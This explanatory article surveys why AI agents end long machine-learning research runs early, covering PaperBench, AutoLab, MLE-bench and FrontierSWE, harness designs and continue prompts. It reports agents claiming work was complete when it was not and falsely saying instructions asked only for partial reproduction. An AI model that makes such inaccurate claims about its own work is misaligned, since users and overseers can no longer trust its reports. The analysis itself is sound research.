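# Premature submission by AI agents on long machine learning research tasks, and prompts that force continued work

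## What does it mean for an agent to submit too early?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command line or a file editor. Researchers now give agents hours to do machine learning research, such as replicating a published paper or making a program run faster. Agents often choose to submit their work with much of that time unused. A submission is premature if more work within the allowed time would probably have raised the score.

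*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Agents had four hours for each of 100 research tasks built from published papers. The prompt asked for six stages of work: forming a hypothesis, searching the literature, running experiments, analysing the results, writing a paper and reviewing it. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It wrote down a hypothesis, an alternative it had rejected and a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong. Then it announced that it had completed the first stage and ended with "Ready for your next instruction", although nobody was there to give one. The agent had run no experiments, the results file that the automatic scorer reads was empty, and the score was zero.

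### The loop and the program around it

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when connected to a harness, or scaffold, a program that gives it prompts and tools, returns the results, and determines when the run ends. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task.

The harness first sends the model a prompt with the task, the rules and a description of each tool. The model replies with text that may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a file. The harness carries out the request on an isolated computer, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model replies again, usually with another call. An agent training a small network might list the data files, write a training script, start it, read the error message and correct the script, and go on like this for hundreds of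 rounds.

Between rounds the model does nothing. It can only make requests, and the harness controls the rest, including the wording of the prompts, the choice of tools, the length of the run, whether the model learns how much time remains, and what to cut when the conversation grows too long. The harness also determines what counts as finishing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters for stopping because a reply that ends the run under one harness may not end it under another.

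### How a run ends

Many research harnesses include a submit tool, which the agent calls to declare its work finished. To discourage early calls, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) presented its version to the models as an "end task" tool, for use only when they were completely finished.

Other harnesses treat any reply without a tool call as the end. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this design in Codex, the company's coding agent. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting a tool, then returns control to the user. That message may well be a question. This causes little trouble when a person is at the keyboard, because their answer restarts the loop.

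Fei and colleagues describe a second run by Qwen3.7-Max, in which the agent started a background job to run some forecasting models on 131,400 hourly records of solar data from India. The agent wrote that it would check the results when they were ready, and asked what it should focus on next. The run was unattended, so no one answered, and asking the question ended the run. The harness killed the job before it finished, and the score was again zero.

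Some runs end without the agent deciding to stop. The harness ends a run that reaches its time or step limit. The conversation can also outgrow the model's context window, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Hundreds of tool calls may fill the window, so PaperBench's harness deletes old messages as the limit approaches. Technical failures can also end a run. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 302 runs that scored zero and found server errors and crashed sandboxes, as well as runs that had used up their time or context. In some runs, a single reply from the model had hung for more than 1,500 seconds of reasoning.

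A run ends in a self-stop when the agent ends it, either by calling the submit tool or by replying without a tool call. Only a self-stop can be a premature submission, so a run that hits its time limit does not count, even if it went badly.

### Two kinds of task, neither with a clear end

PaperBench is an example of the first kind, in which the agent replicates a paper from scratch. It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It has to write all the code itself, including a script that reruns the experiments on a fresh machine. A language model then grades the result against a rubric, a tree of requirements that the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. An item may require that the code for some part of the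 paper exists, that the code ran, or that its results match the published ones. The score is the weighted share of items passed, so partial work earns partial credit.

The agent never sees the rubric or a running score, so it must infer the grading criteria from the paper. It is also unlikely to run out of work. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert needs at least several days to replicate one paper. When they had machine learning PhD students and graduates work for 48 hours on three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4%. So an agent that reports a complete replication after an hour or two is almost certainly wrong, although it may have run out of ideas.

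AutoLab, the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, stands for the second kind, in which the agent improves something that already works. It has 36 tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Each begins with a correct but deliberately mediocre program or model, and the agent has to better some number, such as running time or prediction error. Here the agent can usually measure its own progress with a local test script, and a hidden test sets the final score. Where the aim is speed, the score is

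$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

with limits at 0 and 1. In the formula $m_B$ is the running time of the starting program, $m$ that of the agent's version, and $m_R$ that of a reference solution which a human wrote and which the agent never sees.

On AutoLab's speed tasks, matching the human reference earns only 0.5. In one two-hour task, the starting program took about 750 milliseconds and the reference took 100. The best runs of several models reached between 50 and 80 milliseconds and improved no further, which earns roughly 0.56 to 0.67 under the scoring formula. Claude Opus 4.6 edited and measured its program 44 times in about 40 minutes and reached 18 milliseconds, worth about 0.93. An agent that stopped once it matched the reference would have had a respectable result to report, but it would have scored over 0.4 lower than Claude Opus 4.6. Some other AutoLab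 tasks use a linear scale on which the reference already earns full marks, so an agent can really be finished. On the speed tasks, there is nearly always another trick to try, and the agent can't know beforehand whether it will work.

### When early is too early

A run's declared budget is the time it is allowed, and its used budget is the time it takes. A run ends early if its used budget is far below its declared budget. Whether it ends prematurely depends on how much the agent could have improved its result in the remaining time.

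*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between stopping and working for one more step. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the step produces a new best score, $\mu$ the average improvement when it does, and $c$ the cost of the step, in points. (In this model, $\mu$ depends on headroom, the distance between the run's best score and a reference level for the task.) If $\pi\mu > c$, continuing beats stopping, and an agent that stops anyway gives up at least $\pi\mu - c$ in expectation. The converse, that the agent should stop when $\pi\mu \le c$, is less safe outside the model's assumptions. Retraining a model may yield nothing for two hours and a large improvement in the third, so one unpromising step doesn't by itself justify stopping.

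Much then depends on $c$, which is about zero in most benchmarks. Neither AutoLab's formula nor PaperBench's rubric includes time, so the same work earns the same mark whether it took ten minutes or ten hours.

Whether an agent submitted too early depends partly on the cost of continuing. In an invented example, an agent with a budget of eight hours stops after two, with a score of 40 out of 100. Had it continued, its chance of beating its best score would have been 30% in the third hour, then 24%, 18%, 12%, 6% and finally 3% in the eighth. Each new best would have added 10 points on average.

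| Cost of an hour's work | Best time to stop | Expected net gain forgone by stopping at two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After hour 8 | 9.3 points |
| 1 point | After hour 6 | 4.4 points |
| 4 points | After hour 2 | None |

In every row, the agent stops with three quarters of its budget unused, but stopping is premature in the first two rows and correct in the third.

Most benchmarks use the standard in the zero-cost row, which makes almost any stop short of a perfect score a mistake, since some small chance of improvement nearly always remains. People who pay for the computing may see it differently. Starace and colleagues put the cost of a 12-hour run of OpenAI's o1 at about $400 a paper, and a customer who was satisfied with the first two hours' work might be glad if the agent stopped there.

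Further work can also make an agent's result worse, depending on how the run is scored. Zheng and colleagues credit each run with its best graded attempt, so in their analysis further work cannot lower a score. Xu and colleagues describe a test of the final program, so an agent can lose a good result by continuing. They saw Qwen3.6-Plus reach a strong intermediate version of the 750-millisecond program, wrongly judge that it broke the rules, and discard it. An agent can protect itself if it thinks to keep a copy of its best version.

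Premature submission is also hard to identify in practice, because nobody observes what a stopped run would have scored had it continued. The evidence has to come from other runs of the same model on the same task that kept working, or from experiments that make the agent continue.

### Declaring success, giving up and stopping by accident

Premature submissions do not all come about in the same way, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to prevent them.

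Agents usually declare success when they stop. Zheng and colleagues sorted the final messages of 443 self-stops on AutoLab, and the great majority claimed that the work was complete. Even when such a claim sounds sincere, it is weak evidence that the work is done. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A mismatch between the two is harder to spot in research, because the code may run and every number in the report may be right while half of the paper's experiments are missing.

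An agent may also stop early because it gives up on an obstacle. Starace and colleagues found in their logs that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either a full replication or a problem it could not solve. The harm from giving up depends on the problem. If the agent truly cannot get past it, more time would help little, at least for that part of the task, but if the problem is a failed download that would work on a second try, continuing could help a lot. Xu and colleagues count early give-ups and wrong answers together as a "capability gap". That is defensible for a run that scored zero, but it may classify a lack of persistence as a lack of ability, and the two are already hard to tell apart.

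Finally, the run may end by accident. Zheng and colleagues write that about 11% of the AutoLab self-stops "are not decisions at all". In 5.0% of the self-stops, the agent announced its next step but ended its reply without a tool call. In another 4.3% it wrote out the tool call as ordinary text, and in 1.6% it was waiting for approval from an absent user. These shares come from keyword rules, so they are presumably a little rough. Still, these endings seem to forgo possible improvement, since another run of the same model on the same task overtook 66% of them, compared with about 40% of the runs that ended with a claim of completion.

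The four-turn run is hard to classify. Fei and colleagues label it "premature termination", which they define as giving up at the first sign of friction, but their account of the run mentions no friction. The agent claimed to have finished only the first of six stages, not the whole task. Its last line reads like the end of a chat turn, where a person would normally reply, but the same message contains the word "Stopping", which sounds more deliberate. If the agent was only ending a chat turn, the run ended more by accident than by decision, and a one-line reply might have restarted it. Some harnesses now send such a reply automatically through a stop hook, which is code that intercepts the agent's attempt to finish and tells it to keep working.

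## What happened in PaperBench when agents could not end the task?

Starace and colleagues first tried prompting their agents not to finish early. When that failed, they built a second harness with no tool for ending the task. With this harness, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on PaperBench, compared with 13.2% when it could end the task, and the smaller o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest score under the first harness, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

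Much stronger models have replaced all three since the paper came out in April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to agents today. The comparison is still worth examining, partly because researchers still borrow from the second harness. Preventing o1 from quitting early probably explains some of its gain, but the two harnesses differed in other ways too, and nearly all of the gain was in code that nobody had shown to work.

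### What the score counts

PaperBench's rubrics have three types of item, covering written code, execution and matching results. An item for written code needs only an implementation that looks correct, whether or not it runs. For example, one of the 20 papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget when retrained. Its rubric has one item for writing the code that produces a model's predictions on a test set, another for running a reduced version of the forecasting method and recording its scores, and a third for those scores being worse than the full method's.

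Together, the 20 rubrics contain 3,674 items for written code, 4,076 for execution and 566 for matching results. These totals are a little misleading because one paper, on training neural networks to solve physics equations, supplies 1,815 of the execution items. The weights matter more than the counts. Starace and colleagues set them by hand, based on how important each part is to the paper, not how difficult it is.

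The script that reruns the experiments, reproduce.sh, may take up to 12 hours on the fresh machine. The judge model, o3-mini, then grades each item separately. To grade written code, it reads the source files but not the log from running them. To grade execution, it reads the log as well, and to grade results, it reads the log and the output files. A submission without the script gets zero on every execution and result item, even if its code is good.

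The judge is decent, but its accuracy varies by type of item. Starace and colleagues compared its verdicts with human grades on replications of five papers, using the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of grading error and is 1 for a perfect judge. The judge scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.49 for random marking. It scored 0.94 on result items, 0.82 on execution items and 0.72 on written code. The lower score on code is unsurprising because it is hard to tell whether code is correct without running it.

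In the main experiment, every model had up to 12 hours for each paper, with three runs per paper. The agents had a GPU, a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models. A search of the logs for forbidden websites led to the disqualification of 10 of 646 runs, none of them by o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so cheating penalties don't affect the comparison.

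### Asking agents to keep going

The first harness, BasicAgent, runs a simple tool loop until the model ends the task or time runs out. Starace and colleagues adapted it from an agent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. They wrote its system prompt after trial runs on a few papers had gone wrong in several ways. Some models described a plan for replicating the paper but never called a tool. Reasoning models such as o1 tended to attempt everything in one reply, calling the submit tool with a huge message full of code. Some models did not read the whole paper. Models also "would frequently call the end task tool very quickly".

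Most of the prompt seems written to correct these faults. It tells the model, partly in capitals, to do the replication itself instead of explaining how, to work bit by bit, and to call the file reader several times because it shows only part of a file. The prompt is plain about when to stop: "Keep working until the time limit expires." It also says that the model must have a codebase covering all the paper's findings before ending the task, and that the job is to replicate the whole paper, not "a single part of it or a minimal example".

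Most models still stopped early. Starace and colleagues write in the appendix that the models usually justified stopping by claiming that the instructions had asked for only a partial reproduction. This doesn't quite match the main text, where the models claimed that they had finished the full replication or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. The paper gives no counts, so it is hard to know how common each excuse was.

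The claim about a partial reproduction is plainly false judged by the system prompt alone, but less absurd given the task instructions, which the model received in a separate message. Those instructions told the model to replicate "as many of the core contributions of this paper as possible" in the allotted time, and warned that it might not manage everything. They also told it not to worry if it couldn't reproduce some parts completely, because it would get partial credit. Experiments that appear only in the paper's appendix were out of scope. One passage, which did not apply in these runs, said that the model might find a rubric in its folder, possibly covering only a subset of the tasks, "or even just a single task".

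Near the end, the same instructions required the model to use all the time available "unless you've reproduced all the core contributions of the paper". The model could therefore legitimately finish early, depending on what it considered core. A model that had coded the paper's main method and run it once on a small dataset could have concluded that it qualified. Starace and colleagues do not trace the excuse to any of this wording, and they did not try rewriting it. If the wording was to blame, clearer instructions might have prevented some of the early endings with very little effort.

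### Taking the exit away

IterativeAgent, the second harness, has no submit tool. If the model replies without a tool call, the harness adds a fixed message telling it to continue and calls the model again. A run ends only when it reaches the time limit or fails for technical reasons.

The system prompt changed too. The table compares the two versions.

| Instruction in the system prompt | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
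|---|---|---|
| Use as much of the time as possible and work until the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Work bit by bit, choosing the best next step each time | Yes | Yes |
| Do the replication with the tools, don't explain how to do it | Yes | No |
| Replicate the whole paper, not one part or a minimal example | Yes | No |
| Have a complete codebase before ending the task | Yes | No |
| Check that reproduce.sh really reproduces the results | Yes | No |
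| Keep the codebase clean, editing old files where sensible | No | Yes |
| Use real line breaks when writing code | No | Yes |

Some of the deletions only removed restrictions on a tool that no longer exists. Deleting the line about reproduce.sh is odder, because every point for execution and results depends on that script. A model under IterativeAgent could still learn about the script from the task instructions, which explained it at length, but it had one fewer reminder.

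The continue message tells the model to "take the next step towards replicating the paper", to put the most important parts first, and not to try to do everything at once because there is a lot of time available. The text is fixed, so a model that paused ten minutes before the limit would presumably still have been told that it had plenty of time.

It is not entirely clear how often the models received this message. Starace and colleagues write that they gave the next-step instruction every time they queried the model, but a few lines later they write that they appended the message when a reply contained no tool call. o1 would have received it hundreds of times per run under the first description, but perhaps only a handful of times under the second. They credit the instruction with making early finishes much less likely, apparently separately from the effect of removing the tool.

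### Which models gained

Three models ran under both harnesses. The last two columns, based on PaperBench's full tables, show the number of papers on which each model's mean score over three runs went up or down.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Papers up | Papers down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 8.5 ± 0.8 | 18 | 2 |
| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 16.1 ± 0.1 | 6 | 14 |

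o1's gain is very hard to put down to luck. It rose on every paper, although on one of them, a reinforcement learning paper, only from 14.1% to 14.3%. Part of the change is that failed runs became rarer. Under BasicAgent 10 of o1's 60 runs scored below 5%, and under IterativeAgent only 2 did. But the better runs improved as well. If one takes only the best of o1's three BasicAgent runs on each paper, the average is 18.8%, still well short of the 24.4% that an ordinary IterativeAgent run achieved.

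o3-mini's gain is shakier than it looks. A single paper, on estimating the parameters of simulators, went from 2.0% to 45.5% and accounts for about 2.2 of the 5.9 points. Even on that paper the three IterativeAgent runs scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%. The model did improve a little nearly everywhere else, from almost nothing to slightly more than almost nothing. Starace and colleagues also noticed that o3-mini often struggled to use its tools at all, a problem that more time would not obviously cure.

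Claude's fall looks real, but the evidence for it is weaker than for o1's rise. Claude's score fell on 14 of 20 papers, and a split at least that lopsided would occur about 12% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. One of the 14 falls was only from 14.3% to 14.2%. Claude's per-paper means under BasicAgent also average 19.8%, while the headline table gives 21.0%. Using the lower figure would shrink the drop from 4.9 points to 3.7. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the corresponding averages for o1 and o3-mini match their headline scores.

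### More code, but no more of it working

A breakdown by requirement type shows where the points came from. Each figure is the percentage of the available credit that the model earned.

| Model and harness | Code written | Code executed | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
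| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

o1 more than doubled its score for written code. Its execution score dipped from 5.7 to 4.5, which is within the margin of error, and it matched no results under either harness. o3-mini shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The overall score could nearly double all the same, because written code carries a lot of the weight. A rough calculation from o1's row (43.3, 4.5 and 0 somehow averaging 24.4) puts its share at half or more.

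Agents that could not end the task wrote twice as much plausible code for the paper but got no further with running it. The extra code is of little use for checking whether the paper's findings hold up, because a replication has to produce results. It might still be quite valuable to someone who plans to finish the job by hand.

The judge also grades this part of the score least reliably. A longer run leaves more files, some of which may look right but fail when run. Judge error is unlikely to have produced the whole 24-point increase, because the judge graded both harnesses the same way and marked Claude down on the same type of item. But judge error is still a reason not to read 43.3% as the share of each paper that o1 built correctly.

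The missing reminder about reproduce.sh may have contributed to execution not improving, even though the agents had so much time. A more general clue is that PaperBench scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, with 12 hours allowed. Fully replicating one of these papers usually requires training and testing several models, which seldom takes five minutes, so most scripts either crashed or did only a small part of the work. Starace and colleagues conclude that the models are good at writing a lot of code but poor at integrating it, testing it and getting it to run.

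PaperBench also introduced a cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips execution and grades only the written code. o1 with IterativeAgent scores 43.4% on it. The whole benefit of forced work was in the written code, so measuring it on Code-Dev alone would probably overstate it.

### Most of the score came in the first hour

Starace and colleagues then ran o1 with IterativeAgent for 36 hours, three times as long as before. They saved its work every hour and graded the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. The final average over the 20 papers was 26.0%, only 1.6 points above the 12-hour result. On the four papers for which they plotted progress, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

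The small gain from the longer run came from execution, which rose from 4.5% to 7.4%, and matched results, which rose from zero to 1.4%. The score for written code stayed at 42.4%. With enough hours, o1 apparently did start to get some of its code running, though very slowly.

The human experts worked on the same four papers, three of them for the full 48 hours. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and o1 was ahead for most of the first day. They overtook it after 24 hours, and their scores kept rising in the hours when o1's had nearly leveled off. On the three 48-hour papers, the humans scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. The comparison favors the humans, because three people tried each paper, each on a paper they felt confident about, and only the best of the three continued beyond the first week. They could also use ChatGPT. The humans' best attempts earned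 72.4% of the credit for written code, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results, so they too lost most of their points in the stages after writing the code.

The plateau makes the main result harder to interpret. If o1 under IterativeAgent had most of its final score after one hour, the eleven further hours that the harness made it work added little, and the gap between 13.2% and 24.4% must have opened mostly in the first hour or so. BasicAgent runs may have ended within that hour, many of them after a few minutes, so that o1 missed even the productive early stretch. Or the new prompts may have made o1 more productive while it worked. Knowing how long the BasicAgent runs lasted would help a lot in deciding between these explanations, but PaperBench reports only that models tended not to use the full time.

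### Was it the exit or the prompts?

Starace and colleagues tested two of the four possible combinations of prompts and submit tool: the old prompts with the tool, and the new prompts without it. They did not test o1 with the old prompts and no submit tool, or with the new prompts and the tool still in place. The paper describes IterativeAgent as changing both things and does not claim to have separated their effects.

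Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result gives some idea of how much the prompts could matter. It was the one model that did not frequently finish early, so removing its ability to end the task should have changed its runs relatively little. The new prompts are therefore the most obvious explanation for its drop of four or five points. The extra hours may also have hurt, since Claude presumably would otherwise have stopped early in some runs. PaperBench grades whatever is in the folder at the end, and one bad late edit to reproduce.sh can lose every point for execution. But Claude lost its points on written code, and its execution score barely changed, which fits the prompts better than a broken script.

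The new prompts seem to have lowered Claude's score by 5 points, and they might have changed o1's score by about as much in either direction. Assuming the effects of the prompts and of removing the option to end the task simply add up, removing that option raised o1's score by about 16 points if the prompts hurt o1, or by about 6 if they helped. The published scores are consistent with both estimates. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better than Claude, which would put the gain closer to 6 points.

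PaperBench also speculates that Claude would beat o1's 24.4% if BasicAgent kept its prompts but could not end the task, though it does not test this. The claim is in slight tension with the paper's own logs. Claude needed to gain more than 3.4 points, but it reportedly rarely stopped early, so it had less unused time to gain them. The claim could still be true if Claude stopped early more often than the paper's wording suggests, or if a few very short runs lowered its average.

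Removing the option to end the task probably did help o1. Its logs had been full of early finishes, its near-empty runs mostly disappeared, and the plateau suggests that an hour of work was enough to get most of the gain. The experiment as run doesn't show how many of the 11 points came from removing that option.

### Later runs of the benchmark

An obvious follow-up would be to run one of the two missing harnesses on newer models, but the closest later PaperBench results don't do this.

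OpenAI used PaperBench in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for o3 and o4-mini. o4-mini scored 24% and o3 18%, both without web access, and o4-mini's score was one point above o1's. OpenAI does not name the harness in the card. o1's score of about 23% is close to its IterativeAgent result and far from its BasicAgent one, so OpenAI may well have used a harness that did not let agents end the task, but that is a guess. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI switched to the ten of the 20 papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of external data. It reported that the model scored higher than any of its earlier models, but again did not describe how runs could end, so readers can't tell how much any of these scores depends on the stopping rule.

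The UK AI Security Institute is adapting Starace and colleagues' PaperBench to run inside Inspect, and its version, still marked as work in progress, restores the agent's ability to end the task. By default the agent has a submit tool, 6 hours and a limit of 100 messages, which is roughly 50 rounds of tool use if the harness never trims the conversation. OpenAI's code reminds the agent of the time limit every five steps, but the port does not. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for the general-purpose agent that the port uses, gives the default message for a model that has called no tool. The message asks the model to proceed to the next step, or to call the submit tool if it believes it has finished. IterativeAgent's message told the model that it had plenty of time but did not mention any way to end the task.

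Inspect lets a user turn off the submit tool with a single setting, but by default the run then ends as soon as the model replies without a tool call. UK AISI notes that models sometimes do this by accident, so a run could still end early. To rebuild IterativeAgent in Inspect, a researcher would therefore have to both remove the tool and supply a rule that keeps the agent working after such a reply.

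IterativeAgent's continue message has become somewhat standard. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what agents lose when a harness summarises an overlong conversation. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other recent models on three PaperBench papers in OpenCode, a popular open-source harness. "Because agents tend to stop early", they answered any reply without a tool call with a message telling the agent to take the next step. Since they were studying summarisation, they did not test this rule by running a version without it. They also used Code-Dev, so their setup would not have shown whether the extra work produced code that runs.

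In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both original harnesses with newer models as baselines for their own system, AiScientist. In AiScientist, one agent directs several specialists that keep their notes in shared files. They ran Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-5 on all 20 papers, with 24 hours per paper and GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per paper |
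|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | BasicAgent | 19.26 | $6.25 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | IterativeAgent | 20.60 | $27.44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | AiScientist | 30.52 | $15.67 |
| GLM-5 | BasicAgent | 22.58 | $4.90 |
| GLM-5 | IterativeAgent | 22.37 | $54.90 |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 33.73 | $12.20 |

Neither Gemini-3-Flash nor GLM-5 repeated o1's large gain. Gemini-3-Flash improved by about a point and GLM-5 not at all, although IterativeAgent cost four times as much with Gemini-3-Flash and eleven times as much with GLM-5. Each model's score rose on 12 papers and fell on 8. On a paper about pruning language models, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 24.5% to 3.1% and GLM-5 from 30.8% to 11.9%, whereas all three of the 2025 models had improved on that paper. The table of results shows no repeated runs or error bars, and a full round of grading cost about $832, so much of this may be noise. That noise could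 mask a true gain of two or three points, but almost certainly not one of 11 points.

This comparison has the same confound as the original, because the ability to end the task and the prompts again changed together. Chen and colleagues also don't report how long the BasicAgent runs lasted. They were probably far shorter, given the difference in cost, but not necessarily eleven times shorter, since later steps in a long conversation tend to cost more than early ones.

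If GLM-5 did stop early under BasicAgent, the IterativeAgent results suggest that it did not stop too soon, because about $50 of further work per paper brought no improvement on average. Yet the same model scored 11 points higher with AiScientist, for less than a quarter of IterativeAgent's cost, so there was still plenty to gain on these papers. Chen and colleagues found that IterativeAgent spent less of its long runs on writing code, running experiments and checking results than AiScientist did. They argue that extra rounds help only when the agent can build on what it learned in earlier ones. Whether an agent has stopped too soon may therefore depend on what the harness would have had it do next.

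## How often do agents end long research runs early?

On AutoLab, which has the most detailed records, agents ended roughly six in ten runs themselves, typically with about two thirds of the time left. But on another benchmark, most of the agents that failed were still working when time ran out, and on a third, OpenAI's newest models kept going almost to the limit. How often agents stop early seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model.

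### The first reports

Researchers had noticed agents finishing early before PaperBench was published. Six months earlier, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. An attempt succeeded if it would have won a medal on the competition's human leaderboard.

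The MLE-bench paper tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in three harnesses. In two general-purpose ones, MLAB and OpenHands, runs tended to end early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although the prompt told the model to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, kept prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours were up or it had produced 500 candidate solutions.

GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE's constant prompting may be part of the reason. OpenHands produced a valid submission nearly as often as AIDE (52% of attempts against 55%) but won about half as many medals, as would be expected if it submitted its first working solution. AIDE may also have done better because it was built for Kaggle and searches systematically through variants of a solution. MLAB had other problems, such as opening files thousands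 of lines long until they filled its context window.

Some of the short runs ended unintentionally, when agents in all three harnesses ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and killed the process. Chan and colleagues give no counts in their discussion of early endings, so their observation shows only that the problem existed in 2024.

In MLE-bench, GPT-4o running in AIDE won a good share of its medals in the first couple of hours and added more slowly after that. Raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours and allowing ten times as many candidate solutions increased its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. Quitting after a few minutes would probably have hurt that model's results much more than quitting after half a day.

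### Does persistence explain AutoLab's scores?

Xu and colleagues ran 17 models three times on each AutoLab task. They conclude that the best predictor of a model's score is its persistence (how long it keeps measuring, editing and learning from the results), not the quality of its first attempt. Their main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which came first with an average score of 0.68 and took a median of 57 steps per run. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 stopped much sooner and averaged 0.36 and 0.35.

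The evidence in their analysis doesn't fully support the conclusion. It is mainly plots of each model's average score against its average number of steps, running time and cost. Scores rise with steps and time, but the analysis gives no correlation coefficient and has no matching plot for first attempts, so readers can't check whether persistence predicts scores better than first attempts do. The runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is an exception to the trend, averaging 0.50 with a median of only 12 steps.

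An agent can also run for a long time but try very little. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its whole time budget, but it thought for so long before each step that it took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 runs on GPU programming tasks.

Even a strong correlation between persistence and good results would not show that persistence improves results. Agents may keep working because they are still finding improvements, and stop because they have run out of ideas. Greater general ability could also make agents both more persistent and more successful.

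Xu and colleagues attribute the low ranks of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 mainly to early stopping rather than a lack of ability, but their own harness comparison gives some evidence against this. They also ran GPT-5.4 on 25 of the tasks in a harness whose prompt told it to keep optimizing and not to submit at its first success, and its average score fell by 0.03. If GPT-5.4 had been stopping just short of a much better result, one would expect its score to have risen. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two harnesses also differed in other ways.

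Xu and colleagues reviewed the 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of all runs by 11 of the models, and found that models misjudged time in two opposite ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus frequently ran out of time without submitting anything, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after barely exploring. Xu and colleagues didn't count early give-ups separately, so their review doesn't provide a rate of early stopping. It also excludes runs that stopped early with a modest score above zero, and there may have been many.

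### Rates on AutoLab and FrontierSWE

Zheng and colleagues ran seven models on AutoLab. Agents ended 65.6% of 665 runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the time budget. That is about 38 minutes into a two-hour task, the most common length.

The 665 runs exclude 91 that had technical interruptions or incomplete records. Only 7 of those 91 were self-stops, so the rate across all 756 runs is 59%. Some of the interrupted agents would presumably have stopped on their own later, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures. Both rates include the accidental stops.

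The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Runs the agent ended itself | Median share of budget used, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 ended nearly every run itself, and half of its runs used no more than 21% of the budget, or about 25 minutes of a two-hour task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped almost as early, though both models made unusually fast progress while they were working. The medians for LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly understate early stopping because each model ended just over half of its runs itself. The median run is therefore at the edge of the group that reached the limit, and is a poor guide to how early the other runs ended.

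Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,517 public runs from FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 34 software engineering tasks with a 20-hour cap. Of these, 77.4% ended before the cap. The median early ending came at 53% of the cap, or between ten and eleven hours. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but 98.5% of the early endings came soon after the agent had submitted work for grading, so most appear to be submissions rather than crashes. The share of runs that ended early ranged from 38% to 100% across the nine models.

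Many of the runs that stopped early would probably have scored higher if they had continued. Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that had nearly the same score at that point but kept working. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. This is better evidence than a correlation across models because it holds the model and task fixed. However, the runs weren't randomly assigned to continue, and an agent with a promising idea may be more likely to keep working.

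### Early stopping among other failures

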